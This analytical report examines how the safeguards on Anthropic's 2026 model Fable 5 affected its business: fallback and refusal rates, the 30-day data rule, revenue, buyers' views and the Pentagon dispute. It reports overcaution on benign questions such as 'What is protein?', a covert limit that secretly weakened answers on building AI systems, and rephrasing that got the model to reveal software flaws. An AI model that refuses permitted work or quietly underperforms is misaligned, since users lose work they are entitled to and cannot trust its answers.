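| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its index of ten tests that fell back | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long, multi-step tasks that Fable 5 refused or handed over | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions that Fable 5 refused | Nearly 100% |

All four can be right at once. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or security and all of them fell back, along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 4%, but a biotech company would see a downgrade in nearly every session. Test collections contain a larger share of science questions than ordinary traffic, which explains most of the difference between Anthropic's figure and Artificial Analysis's.

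Anthropic's figure is also a share of sessions. A session of 50 requests counts even if only one falls back, so the share of requests that fell back was probably lower than 5%.

A fallback usually hurts the customer much less than a refusal. Fable 5 came first in Artificial Analysis's index, 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8, even with its fallback answers from Opus 4.8 included. The gap was wider on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without a fallback, while Opus 4.8, tested separately, completed 15.8%.

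Customers who used Fable 5 through the API had a worse experience. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically after a refusal, but the API returned only the refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A company selling a research tool built on Fable 5 could have seen a drop that large even if the average customer noticed no change.

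### False alarms and a hidden limit

Complaints began within hours of the launch. The Understanding AI writer asked "What is protein?" the next day and got a downgrade, though the same question later got a normal answer. According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

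The strongest protest was about a limit that affected far fewer requests. Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building frontier AI models, such as the infrastructure for training them, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, a figure that excludes the fallbacks for biology and security.

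Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible and have flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic had put speed and precision ahead of openness by hiding the safeguard. When it reversed that decision, it warned customers to expect more false alarms for a while.

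The accounting formula from the first section fits this case poorly. Three requests in 10,000 would hardly matter to revenue even if all of them became worthless. But customers could not tell which requests were affected, so anyone who got a poor answer to a machine learning question had reason to suspect the safeguard. Because a hidden safeguard can reduce trust even in answers it didn't affect, a visible one may do less damage even if it triggers more often.

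It is unknown how much this cost Anthropic. Most of the critics the press quoted were researchers and policy commentators, and there is no public count of customers who cancelled or spent less because of the hidden limit.

### Withdrawal, return and narrower classifiers

Days after the launch, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on national security grounds. The model came back on 1 July, after 19 days, with another classifier that Anthropic said might flag some legitimate coding work. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay for it separately, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

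BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 after it, and that its score for restructuring code fell from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind attributed the drops to fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Fallbacks alone could not lower the debugging score below Opus 4.8's own, so either Opus 4.8 is very poor at these debugging tasks or BridgeMind counted blocked tasks as failures. If it counted them as failures, customers with automatic fallback would have seen a much smaller drop.

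Anthropic then narrowed the safeguards for individual models. Claude Opus 5, released in late July, is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks, so biology questions don't trigger a fallback. Cybersecurity questions trigger one less often than they do with Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request, and anything it flags goes to a second model that evaluates the request and the answer. The August update described earlier also narrowed Fable 5's biology classifiers.

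Some irritation comes from the design rather than the error rate. The classifiers for Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text the user never typed can trigger them. After a switch to a weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back, and the same message may then trigger the classifier again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advises editing the message before switching back. Customers can also turn off automatic switching, and organisations with legitimate security or biology work can apply for fewer restrictions.

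According to the same page, Anthropic charges for a request that a biology, distillation or AI development classifier blocks before the model has written anything, even if the block was a mistake. Anthropic says it does this to discourage people from probing the safeguards, and that these classifiers make the fewest mistakes. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage are free. If a request automatically falls back to the weaker model, Anthropic charges that model's rates, whichever classifier blocked it, so most fallbacks reduce what Anthropic earns from a request but don't eliminate it.

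### The 30-day data rule

Anthropic also made it a rule to keep all Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days. This made no difference to individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. But to use Fable 5, organisations had to give up any *zero data retention* arrangement, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers.

The safety argument for storing traffic is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Attackers can also reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. A classifier that checks each request separately will miss these patterns. Stored traffic can also reveal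 that someone is using a customer's stolen login and help Anthropic find and correct false alarms.

The rule created both work and risk for banks, hospitals and law firms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what such firms told the company. If an outside business holds their data, they have to disclose that supplier to their own customers and include it in contracts. Many also operate under strict rules on who may see legal papers or reports on drug safety. A court can also demand any data that exists. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in a copyright case, OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never held their data.

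*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, but gives no number. In one recorded refusal, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, would not submit its private questions under the rule and left Fable 5 out of its verified results. But organisations that refused Fable 5 could keep using older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, under their existing agreements, so Anthropic did not necessarily lose them as customers.

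In an August risk report, two months after the launch, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and risky for its business. The company had already heard the complaints by then, so its use of the future tense suggests that the passage was drafted earlier. AI companies rarely state in writing that they expect a safeguard to lose them business and are adopting it anyway.

It is less clear whether Anthropic adopted the data retention rules entirely by choice. The Financial Times article by Hammond (2026), *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, describes the rules as imposed by the Trump administration, while Anthropic presents them as its own decision. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the 30-day period matches a White House executive order, but that the order set up a voluntary framework.

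On 19 August, OpenAI made a rival offer, confirming zero retention for approved business customers, even on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would scan data stored on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff do not hold. The system would report only the type of activity it found. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reported that an Anthropic employee confirmed the next day that the company was working on something similar with more than 100 customers. Work involving that many customers must have begun before OpenAI's announcement, though competition may have hurried it.

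Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, together with Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Customers can store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, so part of the safeguard's cost is engineering expense rather than lost sales. The company planned to roll it out in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal work with zero retention, but 30-day storage by Anthropic remains the default for everyone else.

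The strict version of the rule therefore lasted about 12 weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three of them, so the rule could have reduced sales of the model for about nine weeks. The customers' response also suggests that they objected more to someone else holding their data than to being monitored, since the new system still monitors them. The new system's design is stronger evidence for this than the praise in Anthropic's announcement, because Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

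### What businesses bought instead

Ramp, a payments company, tracks AI spending by about 70,000 American businesses. In its data, Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's products levelled off at about 11% in August, more than two months after the launch. Until then, businesses had usually moved to the most powerful model available. Within weeks of its release, Opus 5 overtook Fable 5.

In Ramp's figures for July, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Fable 5 had a share of 8.0% and Opus 4.8 had 28.0%. The ten models he lists add up to 63%, so the rest is presumably spending that Ramp could not assign to a model. Excluding it would raise Fable 5's share to about 13%, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

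Analysts and investors told Hammond that the main reasons were that Fable 5 was expensive and that older models could do most of the work. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that data retention had also held back adoption. Opus 5's success doesn't show which factor mattered most, because Opus 5 is cheaper, has lighter classifiers and, unlike Fable 5, works with zero data retention.

When customers use Opus 5 instead of Fable 5, they also still pay Anthropic. If Fable 5 would have had twice its 11% share without the safeguards, and customers did the missing work on another Claude model at half the price, Anthropic would have lost about $5.50 for every $100 it earned, or roughly $0.9 billion on the third quarter's revenue. It would have lost less profit than revenue, because the cheaper model also needs less computing. The loss would be larger if customers took their work to OpenAI.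 Ramp's data may miss some of those customers, since the biggest banks, which cared most about retention, are unlikely to pay for AI through a service like Ramp.

### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Mowshowitz also reports revenue of $35 billion for the 12 months to September and $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025. Assuming that revenue grew steadily through 2025, these figures imply that it at least roughly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, so the third quarter's 45% growth was a slowdown.

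Monthly figures show more precisely when it happened. Anthropic told shareholders that July's revenue came to $65 billion at an annual rate, meaning the month's revenue multiplied by 12. That is about $5.4 billion for July, which leaves $11.4 billion for August and September:

**(16.8 − 5.4) ÷ 2 × 12 ≈ $68 billion at an annual rate**

| Period in 2026 | Revenue at an annual rate | Events |
|---|---|---|
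| May | $47 billion | Fable 5 not yet on sale |
| June | Not published; growth slowed | Fable 5 launched with the data rule, then withdrawn |
| July | $65 billion | Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5 released |
| August and September | About $68 billion on average | Biology classifiers and data rule relaxed; OpenAI's Astra released |

Revenue rose 38% between May and July but was only about 5% higher in August and September than in July. If Anthropic based the July figure on the last weeks of the month, the slowdown was milder, but growth still fell well below its earlier pace.

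This timing makes it less likely that Fable 5's safeguards were the main cause. The classifiers and the data rule were strictest in July, when revenue was growing fast, and Anthropic had begun to relax them before the quarter ended. The effect could have been delayed, because large companies take months to choose a supplier and some may have picked OpenAI during the summer. But several other explanations fit the dates at least as well.

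Hammond reports that the government's order was largely responsible for the slower growth in June. But June is in the second quarter, so the lost sales lowered the base for measuring third-quarter growth and, if anything, made that growth look better. The order may still have done lasting damage if customers began to doubt that Anthropic could guarantee supply. By August, though, analysts and investors considered political uncertainty less important than price and performance.

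Competition fits the dates better than the safeguards do. GPT-5.6 costs much less than Fable 5, and by late August OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion. Kharazian attributed the reversal between OpenAI and Anthropic to the quality of OpenAI's new model and to Fable 5's weak performance with buyers. Astra followed in September. Mowshowitz's list of causes includes the unpopular models Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which would have hurt sales with or without classifiers.

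With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also cut by 75% the charge for information the model has already processed, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The cut makes long tasks cheaper, and it reduces September's revenue unless customers respond by using the model more.

Opus 5.5 may be a better test of whether strict classifiers drive businesses away. Its biology and AI development classifiers are similar to Fable 5's, but in late November it was not on Anthropic's list of models subject to the 30-day rule. Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available in the autumn and expected it to lift fourth-quarter revenue. If it sells well, classifiers of this kind probably did not keep businesses away from Fable 5, and price and data retention are more likely reasons.

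## Whether business buyers pay for safe behaviour

Fable 5's safeguards put some business customers off, but safe behaviour could also win customers. If the chatbot on an insurer's website insults a policyholder or promises cover that doesn't exist, the insurer gets the complaint and possibly the lawsuit. A buyer facing that risk has good reason to pay more for a model that behaves well.

*The dark horse of AI labs*, a mid-2025 Economist article carried by Mint, applies this reasoning to Anthropic. It argues that safety "sells well, too" because businesses want trustworthy and reliable AI. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners told the magazine that the company's focus on safety would benefit it when models one day go badly wrong. His firm is a big backer of Anthropic, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, most of the benefit is still to come and won't show in current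 sales.

### What buyers mean by "safety"

Business buyers use the word for at least four things, and safety training provides only some of them.

| What the buyer wants | Example | Does safety training provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | A shop's chatbot won't help a visitor write threats | Yes |
| Reliability | The chatbot states the refund policy correctly | Partly, but general skill matters more |
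| Data security | Nobody outside the bank can read its prompts | No, this depends on storage and contracts |
| A reputable supplier | The board and the regulator accept the choice | Indirectly at most |

Data security can decide whether a large bank uses a model at all. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of several big American banks, spent months advising Anthropic on what such a bank would need. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), they specified who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. None of these requirements is about refusals, partly because the project was about stored data. But stored data was also what had kept these buyers from using Fable 5.

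The same case shows that one kind of safety can conflict with another, because Anthropic had kept the data to catch misuse. Surveying buyers about whether "safety" matters to them therefore can't show whether they want a model that refuses more.

### What buyers say they choose on

The survey figure that best supports the claim comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Willison (2024) quotes its 2024 report on the reasons organisations most often gave for moving to a new language model:

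- security and safety considerations: 46%
- price: 44%
- performance: 42%
- expanded capabilities: 41%

Safety ranked first by a narrow margin. In a sample of 500, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order could easily be chance. The percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents didn't have to choose between reasons. The wording also combines security with safety, so a company worried about leaks would tick the same box as one worried about harmful answers.

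The companies' behaviour, as the report describes it, suggests they chose models for performance instead. Anthropic's share of the business market doubled from 12% to 24% that year, as some companies moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the best model available.

Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) at Menlo surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies for *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. This time the firm concluded that performance dictates the choice of supplier, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). The two results may differ because the surveys reached different kinds of people. Someone who builds software with a model sees its performance every day, while a compliance officer who has to approve the purchase would probably put security first. Both can be right if a company rules out suppliers on security and then chooses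 among the rest on performance.

A list of reasons also gives no price. To get one, researchers can run a *choice experiment*, in which buyers repeatedly pick between two offers that differ in price and in features such as an independent safety certificate. From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much the certificate adds to an offer's appeal (*a*) and how much each extra dollar takes away (*b*). The certificate is then worth

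**a / b dollars**

To use invented numbers, if the certificate added 0.6 and each extra dollar per user per month subtracted 0.2, buyers would pay about $3 per user per month for it. The public evidence on business buyers of AI models consists mainly of surveys and spending records, which can't produce such a figure. An experiment would also have to state exactly what the certificate covers to avoid the problem with Menlo's wording.

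### Who businesses pay

Menlo also publishes widely quoted figures on market share. Its mid-2025 survey put Anthropic at 32% of the business market for language models, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Aigazine reported that Anthropic had 40% by the end of the year, a figure from Menlo's *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), which combined a survey of 495 American decision-makers with the firm's own model of the market.

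Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic over several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025). State of AI's *Executive Summary*, which summarises the year-end survey, advises anyone who uses the numbers to mention this relationship. Menlo gains if Anthropic looks like the leader, and it chose whom to survey and how to turn the answers into market shares, though the results could still be accurate.

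Ramp's payment records are a useful check because they don't depend on survey answers. The table shows the percentage of American businesses using Ramp that paid each company. The figures up to April come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The later ones come from Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

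| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7 | 36.8 |
| January 2026 | 19.5 | 35.9 |
| March 2026 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| April 2026 | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| May 2026 (new method) | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| October 2026 (new method) | 44.8 | 40.6 |

At the end of 2025, Menlo estimated that Anthropic's market share was well ahead of OpenAI's, while Ramp's table showed more than twice as many businesses paying OpenAI as Anthropic. These findings can both be right, because Ramp counts a company that pays for one subscription the same as a company that spends millions. Anthropic could have had fewer customers who each used far more.

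Ramp changed its method in June to capture more large-company spending, so most of the jump between April and May is not growth. The monthly changes Ramp published with the new figures imply that OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April under the new method, by 39.6% to 38.5%. Anthropic rose rapidly under either method, but the month in which it overtook OpenAI depends on which one is used.

### Reputation or coding ability

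Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety among the large AI companies, and many programmers prefer its models. Either could explain its rise, but most of the evidence points to its popularity with programmers.

In its press release *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2025), Menlo credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with making new kinds of product possible, such as AI code editors and coding agents. Menlo's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to exaggerate the company's success, but no obvious reason to attribute that success to coding rather than safety.

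Spending data is consistent with this. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies in the data. These businesses are mostly technology, finance and technical services firms backed by venture capital. Their engineers can check within minutes whether a model's code works, but few will see how it responds to a request for bomb-making instructions.

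The events of the summer also fit this explanation. Anthropic's growth slowed after OpenAI released a cheaper and stronger model, with no similar change beforehand in the two companies' reputations for safety. But Anthropic also lost some goodwill over Fable 5, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

Customer service would be a better place to look for a safety premium, because businesses there let a model talk to the public on their behalf. Customer service and support teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suspects that these teams are buying chatbots, and expects such uses to rely on cheap, fast models instead of the most capable ones. If that forecast is right, the buyers with the most to lose from a rude or reckless answer won't be paying top prices to avoid one, though a cheap model can still behave well.

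Safety could also have helped Anthropic without any customer paying for it. The Economist's article reports that ethical concerns kept the company from making potentially addictive entertainment products, so it concentrated on software for work. By mid-2025, business customers provided 80% of its revenue. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the company's sincere belief in its mission attracts researchers, and that OpenAI lost a lot of talent to Anthropic. If those researchers made Claude better at programming, coding ability and the commitment to safety are overlapping explanations for Anthropic's success. But the benefit would then come from what employees believe about the company, and would be weak evidence of whether customers value refusals.

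A reputation for safety might repel buyers if the company has to keep mentioning danger to maintain it. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares this to the experience of airlines, which found that raising a fear about themselves was worse than saying nothing. The comparison fits consumers better than it fits banks, because banks' security staff ask about risks whether or not the supplier mentions them.

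### The Pentagon dispute

*What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* (Eadicicco and Goldman, 2026) reports that, in a public dispute in February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its ethical restrictions or lose a $200 million contract and be blacklisted. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled the contract and moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for foreign adversaries. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

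The dispute was about rules of use, not safety training, and the rules placed no burden on ordinary businesses. It therefore tests how much customers value a company's reputation for principle when the restrictions don't affect them.

The direct loss was small. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Even if the Pentagon would have paid the full $200 million within those nine months, the share would be

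**0.2 / (16.3 + 16.8) ≈ 0.6%**

At the time, the contract looked like a slightly larger share of revenue. Fortune (2026) compared it with expected revenue of at least $18 billion for the year, of which it would be about 1.1%.

Anthropic had more to fear from losing the business of the Pentagon's suppliers. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. One expert called this "a death blow", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*. The formal notice was much narrower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on everything else.

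Some defence contractors dropped Claude, as Booth reported for CNBC. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier, according to Fortune (2026). That was bad news for Anthropic, since a customer with several suppliers can easily replace one. The Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its own AI work off Anthropic's models by June, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

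The dispute clearly didn't drive away other businesses in large numbers. Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.8 percentage points in January, before the dispute became a public fight, and by about 11 points over February and March.

It is much less clear that the dispute attracted customers. Booth put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at nearly $20 billion about a week after the blacklisting, up from $14 billion weeks earlier. Much of that rise must have begun before most customers had heard of the dispute. Kharazian describes the growth of engineering budgets early in the year as "hypergrowth", which could explain the new customers even if the dispute had no effect.

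If many buyers had taken Anthropic's side, some should also have left OpenAI. OpenAI's share fell by only 0.7 points over February and March. It then fell by 2.9 points in April, which could be a delayed protest, but that figure comes from the old method, which missed much of what large companies spend. A business that admired Anthropic's stand could also have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Ramp found that the heaviest users of AI typically buy from several suppliers.

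Individual users may have responded more strongly than companies, since they can switch products on principle without anyone's approval. Some of them would later have asked for Claude at work, which Anthropic describes to investors as a way it reaches companies. Their employers would appear in Ramp's data as new customers, but the data couldn't show why they chose Claude.

The government could do far more damage as a regulator than as a customer. In June, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, including customers who had never worked for the military. According to media reports that Roytburg summarises, Amazon researchers had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable 5 to reveal software flaws, and the White House learned of this. Anthropic called the flaws minor, and dozens of security executives objected to the order.

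Anthropic lost a contract in February for keeping restrictions, and lost sales in June because officials thought its restrictions didn't work well enough. The second case supports the commercial argument for strong safeguards, because the company lost sales to every customer over a failure in one part of a product. Its bad relationship with the government may have made officials act faster, but that is hard to establish from outside.

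In August a court found that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that plans to sell shares must warn investors about anything that could hurt its business, and can face lawsuits if it leaves something out. Anthropic's prospectus therefore warns that having safeguards could hurt its business, and that it could also be hurt if they fail.

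Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from its dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also describes a warning that the government's measures could damage the company's reputation among current and potential customers, whatever the outcome. Neither warning gives an amount. "May" is standard legal caution, so the quoted passage is poor evidence that large losses had occurred.

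Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while that of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, devotes 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. The comparison suggests that Anthropic is unusually open about danger or unusually exposed to it, but page counts can't show which, and long lists of risks are common. One listed risk is that Anthropic might discover a model's dangerous ability only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", a phrase The New Republic quotes from the prospectus.

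Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Most companies can pay an insurer to cover rare disasters. A company that can't has to bear more of the loss itself, so it has a stronger financial reason to prevent the disaster. But a large enough loss would bankrupt the company and leave victims to bear the rest, so the company has no further financial reason to prevent an even larger one.

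Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also tells investors that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic can therefore keep a safeguard that loses money, so keeping one doesn't prove that managers expect it to make money. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which could be an example of such a safeguard.

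Mowshowitz reads the document as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The document also argues that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic seems to expect investors to see safety at least partly as an expense. It would have less reason to play down that willingness if it were sure that safety helped sell its products.

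For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for those who had left or cut back. PitchBook's estimate in June was $140 to $170. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

Revenue can grow this much even if many customers leave. If customers responsible for $20 of the original $100 had left over refusals or data rules, the others would have had to raise their spending from $80 to $900, roughly elevenfold instead of ninefold, to produce the same published total. The figures show that safeguards didn't stop Anthropic from growing, but they can't show how much faster it might have grown without them, or whether they helped.

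### Cheaper models with fewer assurances

If business buyers paid much for safety, they would hesitate to use cheap models from suppliers they know little about, and in 2025 they did seem to hesitate. Menlo's year-end survey found that open models had fallen from 19% to 11% of business use in a year, and that Chinese open models made up only 1% of business use of language models through APIs. State of AI attributes this to poor support, difficulty proving regulatory compliance, and the cost of running the models, rather than to weak performance. Compliance is close to what many buyers mean by safety, so this is some evidence that assurances matter to them.

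The hesitation had weakened by 2026. Ramp reported in June that businesses were increasingly choosing cheaper models, including those from China's DeepSeek, though total spending was rising faster than their willingness to switch. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their report found that companies liked the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs consider the trend a security risk, so they had a reason to stress its size.

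These buyers may still care about some kinds of safety. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to an AI company, which can give it better data security than any contract with Anthropic. It mainly gives up the supplier's monitoring and the assurance that somebody else will keep the safeguards working. A business that uses the model only for its own programmers may not miss either.

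Some start-ups left Anthropic more over trust than price. *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that founders turned to cheaper models after Anthropic launched products that competed with its customers' products. One was Claude Design, which some saw as a rival to Figma, a design company and Anthropic partner. Founders also complained about the data rule and Fable 5's limits on AI research. For them, trusting a supplier meant trusting it not to take their business, which a good record on harmful requests did not ensure.

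Some businesses are also willing to buy from a supplier whose safeguards failed publicly, if the product suits their work. SpaceXAI, as Grok's maker is now called, had the fastest growth in Kharazian's October figures, nine months after the scandal over sexualised images. The share of businesses paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Kharazian credits a good coding product, a popular agent and plenty of computing power. The share is still small, and it doesn't include businesses that the scandal put off.

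### Reputation and conduct

Buyers can see a supplier's reputation much more easily than its conduct, and one can improve while the other gets worse. In the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic publicly defended its principles but also loosened its core safety policy to give itself more freedom to compete. Eadicicco and Goldman describe both as part of the same struggle between growth and the company's ideals.

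They compare Anthropic's position with Apple's in 2016, when Apple refused to help investigators unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple drew heavy criticism at first, but privacy later became part of its brand. This suggests that a principled refusal can take years to benefit a company, and that a few months of sales data could miss the gain. But Apple's customers benefited directly because their phones were harder to break into, while a bank that uses Claude gets no such benefit when Anthropic refuses to let the military use it for autonomous weapons.

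In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February policy change, which dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

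The signatories object to how Anthropic develops its most powerful models, while an insurer choosing a chatbot cares how Claude will treat its policyholders. The insurer could agree with the whole statement and still buy Claude because it makes fewer embarrassing mistakes, or reject the statement and choose a cheaper model. Buyers who chose Anthropic because it seemed the responsible option are the most likely to reconsider, and counting them would directly measure what the reputation was worth. Ramp's latest figures end in October, which is too early to count them.
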